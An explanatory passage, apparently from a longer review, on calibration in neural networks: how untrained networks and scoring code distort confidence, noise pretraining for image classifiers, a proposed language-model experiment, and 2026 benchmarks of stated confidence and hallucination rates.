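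Measurements of language models early in training fit these estimates. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and tracked their predictions of 611 words at about 200 points during training. They measured the predictions by surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. Every word's surprisal began at about 14.9 bits, the value for a random guess, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 30,000.

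A network with much larger logits would have started well above that level. Multiplying the large GPT-2's logits by four would raise s²/2 from 0.4 to 6.6 and add about 9 bits to the average surprisal. Chang and Bergen's models then moved from uniform predictions toward the overall frequencies of words, even when this made predictions worse. The surprisal of the rare word "lollipop" rose above the level of a random guess before it fell.

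In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) measured entropy, which is highest when every token has the same probability. They gave the first saved checkpoint of a small OPT model 71 versions of the prompt "They … to the", each with a different verb. The average entropy was 8.857 nats, or 98.3% of the maximum of 9.011. Even if one token accounted for the whole shortfall, its probability would be only about 3%.

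The model had already had some training by this checkpoint, but the shortfall of 0.154 nats is almost exactly what the formula predicts for an untrained network with this model's usual width of 768 and the usual initial weights. So training had probably changed the model very little by then.

A network that gives every token in its vocabulary a low probability can still be highly confident on a multiple-choice test, because researchers often rescale the answer letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. The untrained 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-2 spreads its predictions almost evenly over 50,000 tokens, so each letter might have a probability of only a few thousandths of a percent. After rescaling, however, the formula gives the top letter about 50% on average. The network would be right 25% of the time, so it would be overconfident by about 25 points.

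With an s² of 0.006, the top letter would average only about 27%, so the result depends heavily on how developers set the initial weights. It also depends on the number of options, including for small image classifiers like the untrained ones in Cheon and Paik's work on noise pretraining.

### Errors in the scoring code

Researchers can also use an untrained network to find problems in the software that calculates confidence, because they know the correct result in advance. Uniform predictions should give 25% confidence on a four-option test.

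Schaeffer and Koyejo ran a widely used evaluation program on idealized models that give every token the same probability. When the program scored only the answer letters, all four options tied, and it selected the first. Accuracy on MMLU was therefore 22.95%, the share of questions whose correct answer is listed first. A confidence of 25% would then look 2 points too high because of how the program breaks ties.

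Scoring the full text of each answer causes a much larger error. If every token has a probability of 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, an answer of n tokens has a probability of 1/Vⁿ, so the shortest answer is always the most likely. For example, if the vocabulary has 39,000 tokens and one of four options is two tokens long while the others are each three tokens long, the short option is 39,000 times as likely as each of the others. Its probability is 99.99% after the four are rescaled to add up to 100%.

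This problem also occurs on real tests. With a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the average surprisal of the correct MMLU answer was 40 bits after rescaling, compared with the 2 bits it would have been if each option had a probability of 25%. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the error. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities would remove the error for a uniform model, because every answer would then get the same score.

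A trained model's probabilities also contain information about the answers, but the same scoring method can still favor short answers. If untrained copies of the model are much more confident when one option is shorter than the others, researchers should fix the scoring before interpreting the trained model's confidence.

### Content-free prompts

To find preferences that a model picked up from its training text, which an untrained network cannot show, researchers can give the trained model an input with no content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced this method in *Calibrate Before Use*. They kept the instructions and worked examples in a prompt but replaced the question with something like "N/A". Such an input gives no reason to prefer any answer, so any preference must come from the model's training or the rest of the prompt.

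Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and it gives "positive" a probability of 70% when the review is the content-free text "N/A". For a real review, it gives "positive" 60% and "negative" 40%. Dividing these by the probabilities for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33, which become 39% and 61% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The corrected label is therefore "negative", because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the real review than for "N/A".

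"Calibrate" in the paper's title means removing this preference. The corrected probabilities may still not match the model's accuracy, so researchers have to compare the two on questions with known answers.

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how far trained models' predictions are from uniform when prompts are empty or consist of random characters, nonsense syllables or other nearly meaningless text. For three transformers with 27 to 70 billion parameters, entropy averaged about 30% below the maximum, compared with 1.7% for the first OPT checkpoint. Prompts with real content increased the shortfall only slightly, to about 34%. Hryszko concludes that most of the shortfall comes from the models' weights, not the prompt.

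This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. Each average covers about 500 generated tokens, and after the first few the model is continuing its own text, so it no longer lacks context. The shortfall also had a standard deviation of 0.44 across tokens, close to the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.30, so almost all the values must have been near 0 or near 1. Nearly uniform predictions at most positions would be strange for a trained model, and a recording error might explain them.

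As with random token strings, low confidence on "N/A" is no evidence of low confidence on questions about an invented physicist.

### Why an untrained network can't test for missing knowledge

Every question is unknown to an untrained network. If asked when Niels Bohr was born, an untrained GPT-2 would give any particular two-token year a probability of very roughly 1 in 2.5 billion. It would do much the same for Niels Torv, an invented physicist. Its confidence and accuracy are both practically zero, so it is calibrated on both questions even though it can't distinguish the real physicist from the invented one.

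An untrained baseline still helps interpret a trained model's results. In the earlier matched pair, a trained model gave Bohr's birth year 99% confidence and an invented year for Torv 60%. If untrained copies give both years almost no probability under the same scoring, the architecture and scoring code alone can't explain the 60%. The model must have learned something that makes the invented year seem likely, such as when other Danish physicists were born.

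If the untrained copies were overconfident instead, the result would be harder to interpret. The trained model's overconfidence could still have a different cause, because training changes both the scale of the logits and which outputs they favor. Researchers would have to follow calibration through later checkpoints to tell whether the cause is the same.

The baseline also cannot show whether the trained model was less confident about Torv than about Bohr because it had not learned the fact or because the name was unusual. An untrained copy has learned no facts, so it would behave the same way in either case. A second trained model that has learned different facts is still the better comparison for this purpose.

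## Pretraining on random noise

If a network is overconfident before it has learned anything, correcting this before it trains on real data might help. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) do this by training the network on random inputs with random labels. The idea comes from the neuroscience finding that the sensory areas of an animal's brain are active before birth. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a press release from Cheon and Paik's university, KAIST.

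The preprint's experiments use small image classifiers. Cheon and Paik expect the method to work on language models too, but they did not test any.

### The procedure

Their networks sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images, into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The training has two phases:

1. Start with ordinary random weights.
2. Make a noise image of 32 × 32 pixels in three colors by drawing 3,072 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
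3. Pick one of the ten classes as its label, with equal chances.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error, as in normal training.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new noise and new labels each time.
6. Train on real photographs with their real labels.

The labels have to be new each time because a large network can memorize a fixed set of random labels and become very confident in them. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) shows this kind of memorization in a network trained with 60% of its labels changed to wrong classes. After enough training, the network began to learn the wrong labels and its performance got worse.

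### Why random labels lower confidence

Suppose the network gives class k a probability of pₖ for some noise image. The label is equally likely to be any of the ten classes, whatever the image looks like, so the expected cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/10) Σₖ ln pₖ

The average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The ten probabilities sum to one, so they average 1/10, and L is at least −ln(1/10) = ln 10 = 2.30. It reaches this minimum only when every class has a probability of 10%. The expected loss is 2.42 if the network gives one class 30% and splits the rest evenly, and 4.15 if it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each.

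The gradient shows how training gets there. If zₖ is the logit for class k, then

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1/10

Each training step raises the logit of the randomly chosen label. Every class is chosen equally often, so on average a step lowers the logits of classes with probabilities above 10% and raises those of classes below 10%. The network can't learn to predict the labels, so its accuracy stays at about 10% while its confidence falls towards the same level.

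Cheon and Paik specify cross-entropy loss for a two-class demonstration, but for ten classes they mention only the "distance" between output and label. If they mean squared error, the result is the same, because the best prediction is still the average label, which is 1/10 for each class.

### From noise to photographs

This argument only covers images of random noise. In principle, a network could be uncertain about noise and still be confident about photographs, in which neighboring pixels usually have similar colors.

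Cheon and Paik checked this by showing the networks real images during the noise phase, without training on them. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Confidence on both fell towards 10%, while accuracy stayed at chance. This is probably because the simplest way to spread predictions evenly across the classes for all kinds of noise is to make the logits small in general, which also affects photographs.

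They also demonstrated the effect with a tiny network that has two inputs, ten hidden units and two output classes, so they could map its confidence for every combination of input values. Before the noise phase, confidence was uneven across the map and high in some areas. Afterwards, it was close to 50% almost everywhere. The noise phase also reduced the initial bias towards one class in both this network and the larger ones.

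The larger networks probably started out overconfident. With the initial weights that Cheon and Paik describe, the logits for the ten classes should have a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.4, depending on how the code applies batch normalization. That would give an average confidence of roughly 30% to 40%, compared with an accuracy of 10%.

### Results on small image classifiers

The main experiments used feedforward networks with two to six layers and 256 units in each hidden layer. Every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. Cheon and Paik trained the networks on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images, with and without the noise phase, and kept the other conditions the same.

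Without the noise phase, most of the networks were overconfident. ECE was highest for the deepest networks with the fewest training images. Noise pretraining lowered ECE at every depth and training set size, and lowered it most for those networks.

The most detailed results come from six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, with ten networks of each kind. After noise pretraining, average confidence no longer differed significantly from average accuracy (P = 0.43), but ten networks might be too few to detect a small difference. ECE, a stricter test than comparing the averages, was also lower with noise pretraining (P < 0.001).

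With ten networks in each group, a P value this low means that the pretrained network had the lower ECE in more than 90% of the possible pairings. The improvement was very consistent, but the P value doesn't measure how large it was. The preprint reports ECE and AUROC only in plots.

The pretrained networks were also more accurate, which could have improved their calibration. Cheon and Paik therefore compared the two kinds of network at a point in training where their accuracy was equal, and the pretrained ones still had lower ECE. They also had lower ECE after an equal number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Pretrained networks learn faster, so in the first comparison they probably had fewer epochs in which to overfit. In the second, the two kinds of network could differ in accuracy. But the improvement is harder to dismiss because it appears in both comparisons.

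It also appeared with feedback alignment, an alternative training method that sends errors backward through fixed random connections.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) test measured how confident networks trained on CIFAR-10 were when shown house numbers from SVHN. None of CIFAR-10's ten classes is a digit, so every answer is wrong and the right confidence is zero, though a network's confidence in its top answer can't fall below 10% with ten classes. Networks without noise pretraining were often highly confident, while the confidence of those pretrained on noise was closer to 10%.

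Cheon and Paik then used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. Noise pretraining increased AUROC, the chance that a random CIFAR-10 photograph gets higher confidence than a random house number, again with P < 0.001 across ten networks of each kind. This is stronger evidence than the drop in average confidence, because AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

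House numbers are an easy test, though, because they look very different from animals and vehicles. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal would be closer to a question about an invented physicist. The OOD comparison also doesn't control for accuracy, and more accurate classifiers may be better at detecting unfamiliar images anyway.

### Does random initialization cause overconfidence?

The improvement is real for these networks, but its explanation is less certain. The conference abstract *Uncertainty-Calibrated Network Initialization via Pretraining with Random Noise* (Cheon and Paik, 2025) calls random initialization "a fundamental cause" of miscalibration and argues that overconfidence at the start prevents confidence from matching accuracy later. KAIST's press release says only that it "may be" a fundamental cause.

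Noise pretraining shrinks the logits, weakens the preference for one class and alters the weights in the hidden layers. The preprint compares it with conventional random weights, but not with other ways of making the initial predictions even. The simplest is to set the output weights to zero, which gives every class a probability of exactly 10% without any noise training. If this worked equally well, it would support the claim about initialization but make the noise unnecessary. If it didn't help at all, the benefit would have to come from changes in the hidden layers.

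Initialization also can't explain why the amount of training data affects calibration so much. The networks trained on 500 images started with the same kind of random weights as those trained on 32,000, but were much worse calibrated. Overfitting, in which a network becomes very confident by learning a small training set almost perfectly, explains this more directly.

This is also one of the usual explanations, according to the review of earlier work in *h-calibration* (2025). *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) supports it by finding that networks tend to be calibrated on their training data. Poor calibration on new data is then related to the difference in performance between the two sets. Noise pretraining could work by reducing that difference, which would fit the pretrained networks' higher accuracy and lower test loss.

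Researchers can also improve calibration without changing the initial weights. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) removes the part of each training update that only makes the existing weights larger or smaller. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels, this reduced overconfidence without changing accuracy. The networks had about as little data as those in Cheon and Paik's experiments, so overconfidence in this setting depends at least partly on what happens during training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) finds that models are better calibrated early in training than later.

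Random initialization probably contributes to overconfidence when a network has little data, since brief pretraining on random noise has a lasting effect. But the experiments don't show that initialization is the main cause.

### Pretraining on real images

Pretraining on photographs also improves calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained image networks on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. They compared these networks with ones trained only on the smaller datasets. The calibration error in this table is similar to ECE, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates familiar images from OOD ones, such as textures, scenes and noise.

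| Dataset | Calibration error without pretraining | With pretraining | OOD AUROC without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.915 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3% | 2.5% | 0.694 | 0.831 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0% | 2.9% | 0.718 | 0.739 |

The choice of photographs made little difference. On CIFAR-10, a second measure of calibration error, which gives large errors more weight, fell from 6.4% to 2.9% after pretraining on ImageNet and to 3.1% after pretraining on photographs of places.

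The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the two groups had different training schedules. Networks without pretraining trained for 100 epochs on the target dataset, while pretrained ones needed only 10 on CIFAR and 20 on Tiny ImageNet, with a much lower learning rate. Some of the improvement may come from less training on the smaller target dataset, where a network can overfit.

These results also weaken the case that a network must start with even predictions to be well calibrated. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the fine-tuned networks needed a new output layer. If that layer's initial weights were random, as is common, the networks may have started fine-tuning with overconfident predictions and still become well calibrated.

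The results can't show whether real images work better than noise, because the two studies used different networks and amounts of data. Networks also learn useful features from real photographs, such as edges and shapes. Noise doesn't have to be collected, and it works in fields without a large dataset to pretrain on, such as rare-disease imaging. A direct comparison would need the same network and the same fine-tuning schedule after both kinds of pretraining.

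### Large vision models

Large vision models are evidence against Cheon and Paik's claim that miscalibration is "inevitable" as networks become more complex. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated. Two of the best-calibrated families were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers (which are built from simple feedforward layers). Both were pretrained on large collections of labeled images, not on noise.

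Within most families, larger models had slightly higher calibration errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On distorted photographs, however, larger models tended to be better calibrated. A trend found on familiar images therefore doesn't necessarily hold on unfamiliar ones.

More pretraining data did not explain the good calibration. The study compared versions of one model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After a standard correction for average overconfidence, their expected calibration errors were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Pretraining for longer made models more accurate but worse calibrated. Differences between model families remained, which suggests that architecture matters, though the study doesn't identify which part of it.

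This may be consistent with the improvement that Hendrycks and colleagues found, because they compared pretraining with no pretraining, while the later study compared different amounts of pretraining. Some pretraining may help a lot even if adding more does little.

The study did not vary the initial weights, so it can't rule out an effect of initialization. But it shows that large networks can be well calibrated without noise pretraining. It also suggests that small improvements in calibration may matter less than accuracy. In one comparison, a model's accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than another's, but its ECE was 0.9 points worse. In a simulation where a user could reject uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty, the more accurate model was the better choice as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of them.

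### What carries over to language models

Cheon and Paik argue that their method should work on any model that outputs probabilities, whatever its size or purpose. Language models do, and the derivation applies to them almost unchanged. If researchers train a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens to predict random tokens from random tokens, its loss is lowest when it gives every token the same probability. The minimum is ln 50,000, or about 10.8.

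However, an untrained language model usually starts close to this point already, so it has less initial confidence to remove than a classifier with ten classes. Noise pretraining could still reduce the overconfidence that appears when researchers rescale the probabilities of four answer letters. But a model has to train on a lot of text before it can answer exam questions, and that training changes those probabilities far more than the noise phase does.

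A more basic problem is that uniform predictions mean different things in the two kinds of model. An image classifier's ten outputs are its ten possible answers, so giving each one 10% expresses ignorance well. A language model's outputs are tokens, or pieces of text, and most of them make no sense as the next word. Suppose a model has no information about the birth year of the invented physicist Niels Torv, except that it was probably in the twentieth century. It should give each of the 100 years a probability of about 1% and almost nothing to tokens such as "banana" or a closing bracket. Writing "I don't know" also requires the model to be confident about which words come next.

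The noise also differs from the questions on which language models are overconfident. The question about Torv has the same form as thousands of questions with real answers, and the model learns from text that such questions are usually answered with a year. Learning low confidence on random tokens does not teach it to be less confident about Torv than about Niels Bohr.

Training on text may also erase any effect of the noise phase. Cheon and Paik used at most 32,000 photographs, and the benefit was greatest with small training sets. A language model trains on billions or trillions of tokens, most of them only a few times, so overfitting is a smaller problem. Many base models are fairly well calibrated without noise pretraining, as GPT-4 was before reinforcement learning.

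However, brief changes at the start of training can have lasting effects. MIT CSAIL's *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential* describes deep feedforward networks that trained on random noise for a few steps, guided by a second network, before training on the real task. Networks of this type usually overfit immediately, but these remained stable and reached a lower training loss. Li and colleagues also found that a trace of a language model's initial pattern can survive training. Neither result concerns calibration, but both are reasons to doubt that training erases everything about a network's initial state.

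Noise pretraining seems more promising for small parts that developers add to a trained language model. One example is the output that P(IK) adds to predict whether the model knows an answer. Much like Cheon and Paik's classifiers, this output has only two classes, may start with random weights and often trains on just a few thousand labeled examples. Researchers could train it on noise while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so that the noise doesn't damage what the model has learned. They would also need to try setting the output's weights to zero, which is simpler and gives the same 50% starting point.

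Another option is to use noise after training, which avoids the question of whether its effect lasts. *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) attaches a small model to a trained network and uses noise to teach the small model when to be uncertain. The original network stays unchanged.

### An experiment on language models

Cheon and Paik point out that training a large language model can cost millions of dollars, but a first test doesn't need a model that large. Researchers could train several versions of a transformer with about 100 million parameters on the same text in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

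| Version | Start | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Ordinary random weights | The baseline |
| Noise | Training on random tokens until the loss is close to 10.8 | The full method |
| Zero output | Ordinary random weights, with the output weights set to zero | Whether even predictions are enough |
| Noise with new output | Noise training, followed by new random output weights | Whether the benefit comes from the hidden layers |
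| Large logits | Ordinary random weights, with the output weights multiplied by four | Whether more initial confidence leads to more overconfidence later |
| Extra text | Ordinary random weights and as many extra steps on real text as the noise version spends on noise | Whether additional training explains the benefit |

The models should have separate input and output weights. In designs that use the same weights for both, such as GPT-2, setting the output weights to zero would also erase the model's representation of its input.

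Researchers would also control which facts the models can learn. They could invent several thousand people, give each a random birth year between 1900 and 1999, and add short biographies of some of them to the training text. Some people would appear 100 times, others ten times or once, and the rest never. Researchers would assign names to these groups at random, so that the wording of a question gives no clue about whether the model has seen the answer.

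This also provides an exact standard for confidence. For a person who never appears in the text, every year is equally likely, so the right confidence in any year is 1%. A model that assigns 20% to its top year is overconfident by 19 percentage points. Confidence should be much higher for people who appear 100 times, so a method that lowers it for everyone would do badly on them.

The researchers would measure answer probabilities at many points during training, then fine-tune every version on the same small set of questions and answers and measure them again. The second measurement matters because fine-tuning uses much less data, and noise pretraining helped image classifiers most when data was limited. The set should include some questions whose correct reply is "I don't know", so the models can also learn to abstain. None of the people in these questions should appear in the final test.

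Each version needs several runs with different random weights, ideally ten, as in the original study. The results should include average confidence, accuracy and Brier score for each group of people, and AUROC across the groups. Comparing the versions at equal accuracy and after equal amounts of text, as in the image experiments, would help separate better calibration from faster learning.

If the noise version is less overconfident about people it has never seen, but just as accurate and confident about those it knows well, the method works on language models of this size. If the zero-output version does equally well, the noise is unnecessary. If the advantage appears early but disappears by the end, that would mean training on text erases the effect, and researchers could repeat the experiment with less text to find out when it disappears.

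If the advantage of noise pretraining lasts, the researchers would still need to check whether temperature scaling can match it. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number, which they would choose using only people the model has seen. If this makes the conventional version as well calibrated as the noise version on people neither has seen, noise pretraining has only changed the overall level of confidence, and developers could get the same result more easily after training.

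## What tests of current models find

Outsiders can usually test only the finished model that a developer releases. Three evaluations from 2026 cover many of the best-known models. Two of them record the confidence that models state with each answer. The third measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, and it is the only one that includes models released in autumn 2026.

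### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, asking them to state the probability that each answer was right. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

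Results varied widely between models and between sets of questions. This table gives average confidence, followed by accuracy, for three of the models.

| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 86% / 36% | 71% / 45% | 82% / 97% |
| Judging an answer that the prompt supplies | 76% / 52% | 96% / 52% | 54% / 52% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% / 85% | 92% / 84% | 83% / 86% |
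| Age at death | 60% / 55% | 50% / 54% | 54% / 54% |
| Science trivia | 92% / 97% | 92% / 97% | 83% / 98% |
| Reading comprehension | 79% / 93% | 83% / 99% | 76% / 98% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on reading comprehension. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was rarely overconfident. On the logic puzzles, four of the 11 models got at least 95% right, while the other seven got 29% to 45% right but stated average confidences of 64% to 90%.

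In the second row, the prompt presented each answer as one the model had already given, and about half of these answers were deliberately wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's 96% may therefore reflect a tendency to defend answers attributed to it.

These sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, the age-at-death questions in the table. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death, then states how likely the estimate is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, but official life tables make it possible to calculate the right confidence. For an estimate k and a margin of r years, it is

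P(correct) = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. If the person has a 60% chance of reaching 80, and 6% of 80-year-olds die within the year, age 80 adds 3.6 percentage points to the total.

With a margin of one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but their estimates had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, and their estimates had a 92.0% chance of being right. The models lowered their confidence for harder questions, but by only about half as much as they should have.

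Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. It can arise without any general bias towards certainty. For example, someone who always states 70% confidence is overconfident on questions they get right 40% of the time and underconfident on questions they get right 95% of the time. The average overconfidence of 9 points therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the study included.

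Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. On their scale, 0 means confidence fully tracks difficulty and 1 means it doesn't change with difficulty. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models averaged 0.73. The oldest Claude model, Claude Haiku 3, scored 0.996, so its confidence was practically the same at every level of difficulty.

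Some models may have memorized the life tables, which are public. A language model used as a judge found clear signs of specific table values in over 70% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 replies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.040, so good calibration on LifeEval doesn't require memorization. The hard-easy effect also remained in replies that showed no sign of the tables.

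The logic puzzles are weaker evidence. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the original 230. That sample is large enough to establish a 50-point gap but too small to establish a five-point gap.

### Confidence on unknowable questions

ConfidenceBench has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a specific word from a well-known text, and unknowable facts. One of the unknowable questions asks what color a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner was on April 1, 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the test three times to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and once to a human volunteer.

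The table includes the best performers and all five models that did worse than the chance baseline of 0.1875. The last column shows the approximate Brier score each model would get if it gave its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
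| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Claude's is a bigger improvement on the score it would have had with constant confidence. More of Gemini's score comes from accuracy. The volunteer's score showed the biggest improvement over constant confidence, but the volunteer had internet access and a minute for each question. Of the five models below the chance baseline, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have with constant confidence.

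GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. Its score at high effort, 0.121, is too close to the standard-effort score to distinguish, because scores varied by about 0.01 between runs.

On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% confidence. The stronger models were underconfident, because they guessed right more than 25% of the time. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right.

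The Brier score penalizes such lucky or well-informed guesses. If a model always states 25% and is right on a share q of the questions, its expected score is

0.75² × q + 0.25² × (1 − q) = 0.0625 + 0.5q

The score is 0.1875 when q is 25% and 0.2625 when q is 40%, so better guessing worsens the score. A score above the chance baseline on unknowable questions therefore does not necessarily indicate overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the baseline in all four categories, yet it was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions.

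The prompt also made these questions easier by telling the models that 25 means "you are guessing randomly among the 4 options", so a model only had to recognize that it was guessing. A question without options, such as the one about Niels Torv's birth year, has no such reference number, and the right confidence is close to zero.

### How often models guess instead of declining

AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests whether models decline questions they can't answer. Its current version has 3,000 free-response questions, according to Artificial Analysis, on subjects that include law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

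hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Correct answers are not in the formula, so the rate covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
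| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rates for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is almost three times as high at high effort as at medium. The effort labels "max" and "high" come from different companies and don't correspond to equal amounts of computation.

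These rates measure willingness to guess, not calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 90% confidence in its answers to 600 questions and 10% confidence in its answers to 400 others. If it answers only the first group, it gets 540 right and 60 wrong and declines 400. Its hallucination rate is then 13%, because it answered wrongly on 60 of the 460 questions it didn't get right. If it answers everything, it gets 580 right and 420 wrong, and its rate rises to 100%, even though its confidence is just as accurate as before.

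A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, at 8%. Learning more can raise the rate. A model with 50 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 declined questions has a rate of 25/50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 25/30, or 83%, although it makes no new mistakes.

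Artificial Analysis therefore also reports a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, because it answers the most questions correctly (79%). These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly and declines or partly answers about 9%, which would be a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11% when it took first place in October.

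Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Even an ideally calibrated model would sometimes be wrong when answering to maximize its net score, so the hallucination rate that gives the best score is above zero.

The rates have changed quickly. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that the trend has reversed, because Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others.

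### Developers' figures and Humanity's Last Exam

Developers also publish hallucination rates, but these can differ greatly from other organizations' figures. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a rate of 2% for that model and 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found that earlier saved versions of the page had given 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 51% and 92% for the same two models. Both sources show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but a hallucination rate means little without the questions and formula used to produce it.

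None of these figures compares confidence with accuracy, and neither did the technical reports that Hu and colleagues reviewed.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from experts, had models state a confidence with each answer and reported calibration error as well as accuracy. The newer versions that Artificial Analysis runs don't measure calibration error. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 revised questions, checks only whether the answer is right. Another version from Artificial Analysis is multiple-choice and lets models decline to answer. It is therefore easier to find out how often the newest models guess than how well calibrated they are.

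### Rewording the prompt

A model's stated confidence would be of little use if it changed whenever a request was reworded. Xia and colleagues tested for this in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They kept each question the same but worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidences only where the model's answers had the same meaning.

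They also sampled ten answers to each question with a single prompt, to see whether confidence changed when the answer's meaning changed. The table shows average results on PopQA, the question set that includes many rare facts.

| Method | Typical variation when the instruction changes | Extra difference when the answer's meaning changes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 2 points | 7 points | 0.61 |
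| Probability of the answer tokens | 5 points | 20 points | 0.39 |
| P(True) | 7 points | 25 points | 0.33 |
| P(IK) | 3 points | 0 points | 0.08 |

Verbalized confidence barely changed with the wording of the instruction or with the answer. If a model first gave Torv's birth year as 1921 and then as 1934, it would probably give nearly the same confidence both times. The stability across wordings is not very reassuring, since a model that always outputs 90% would be perfectly stable. P(IK) can't vary with the answer, because it uses only the question. Its low ECE is also partly due to training on other questions from the same datasets.

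Difficulty affected calibration much more than wording did. The expected calibration error (ECE) of verbalized confidence was 0.15 on science questions and 0.61 on PopQA, which fits the hard-easy effect in LifeEval.

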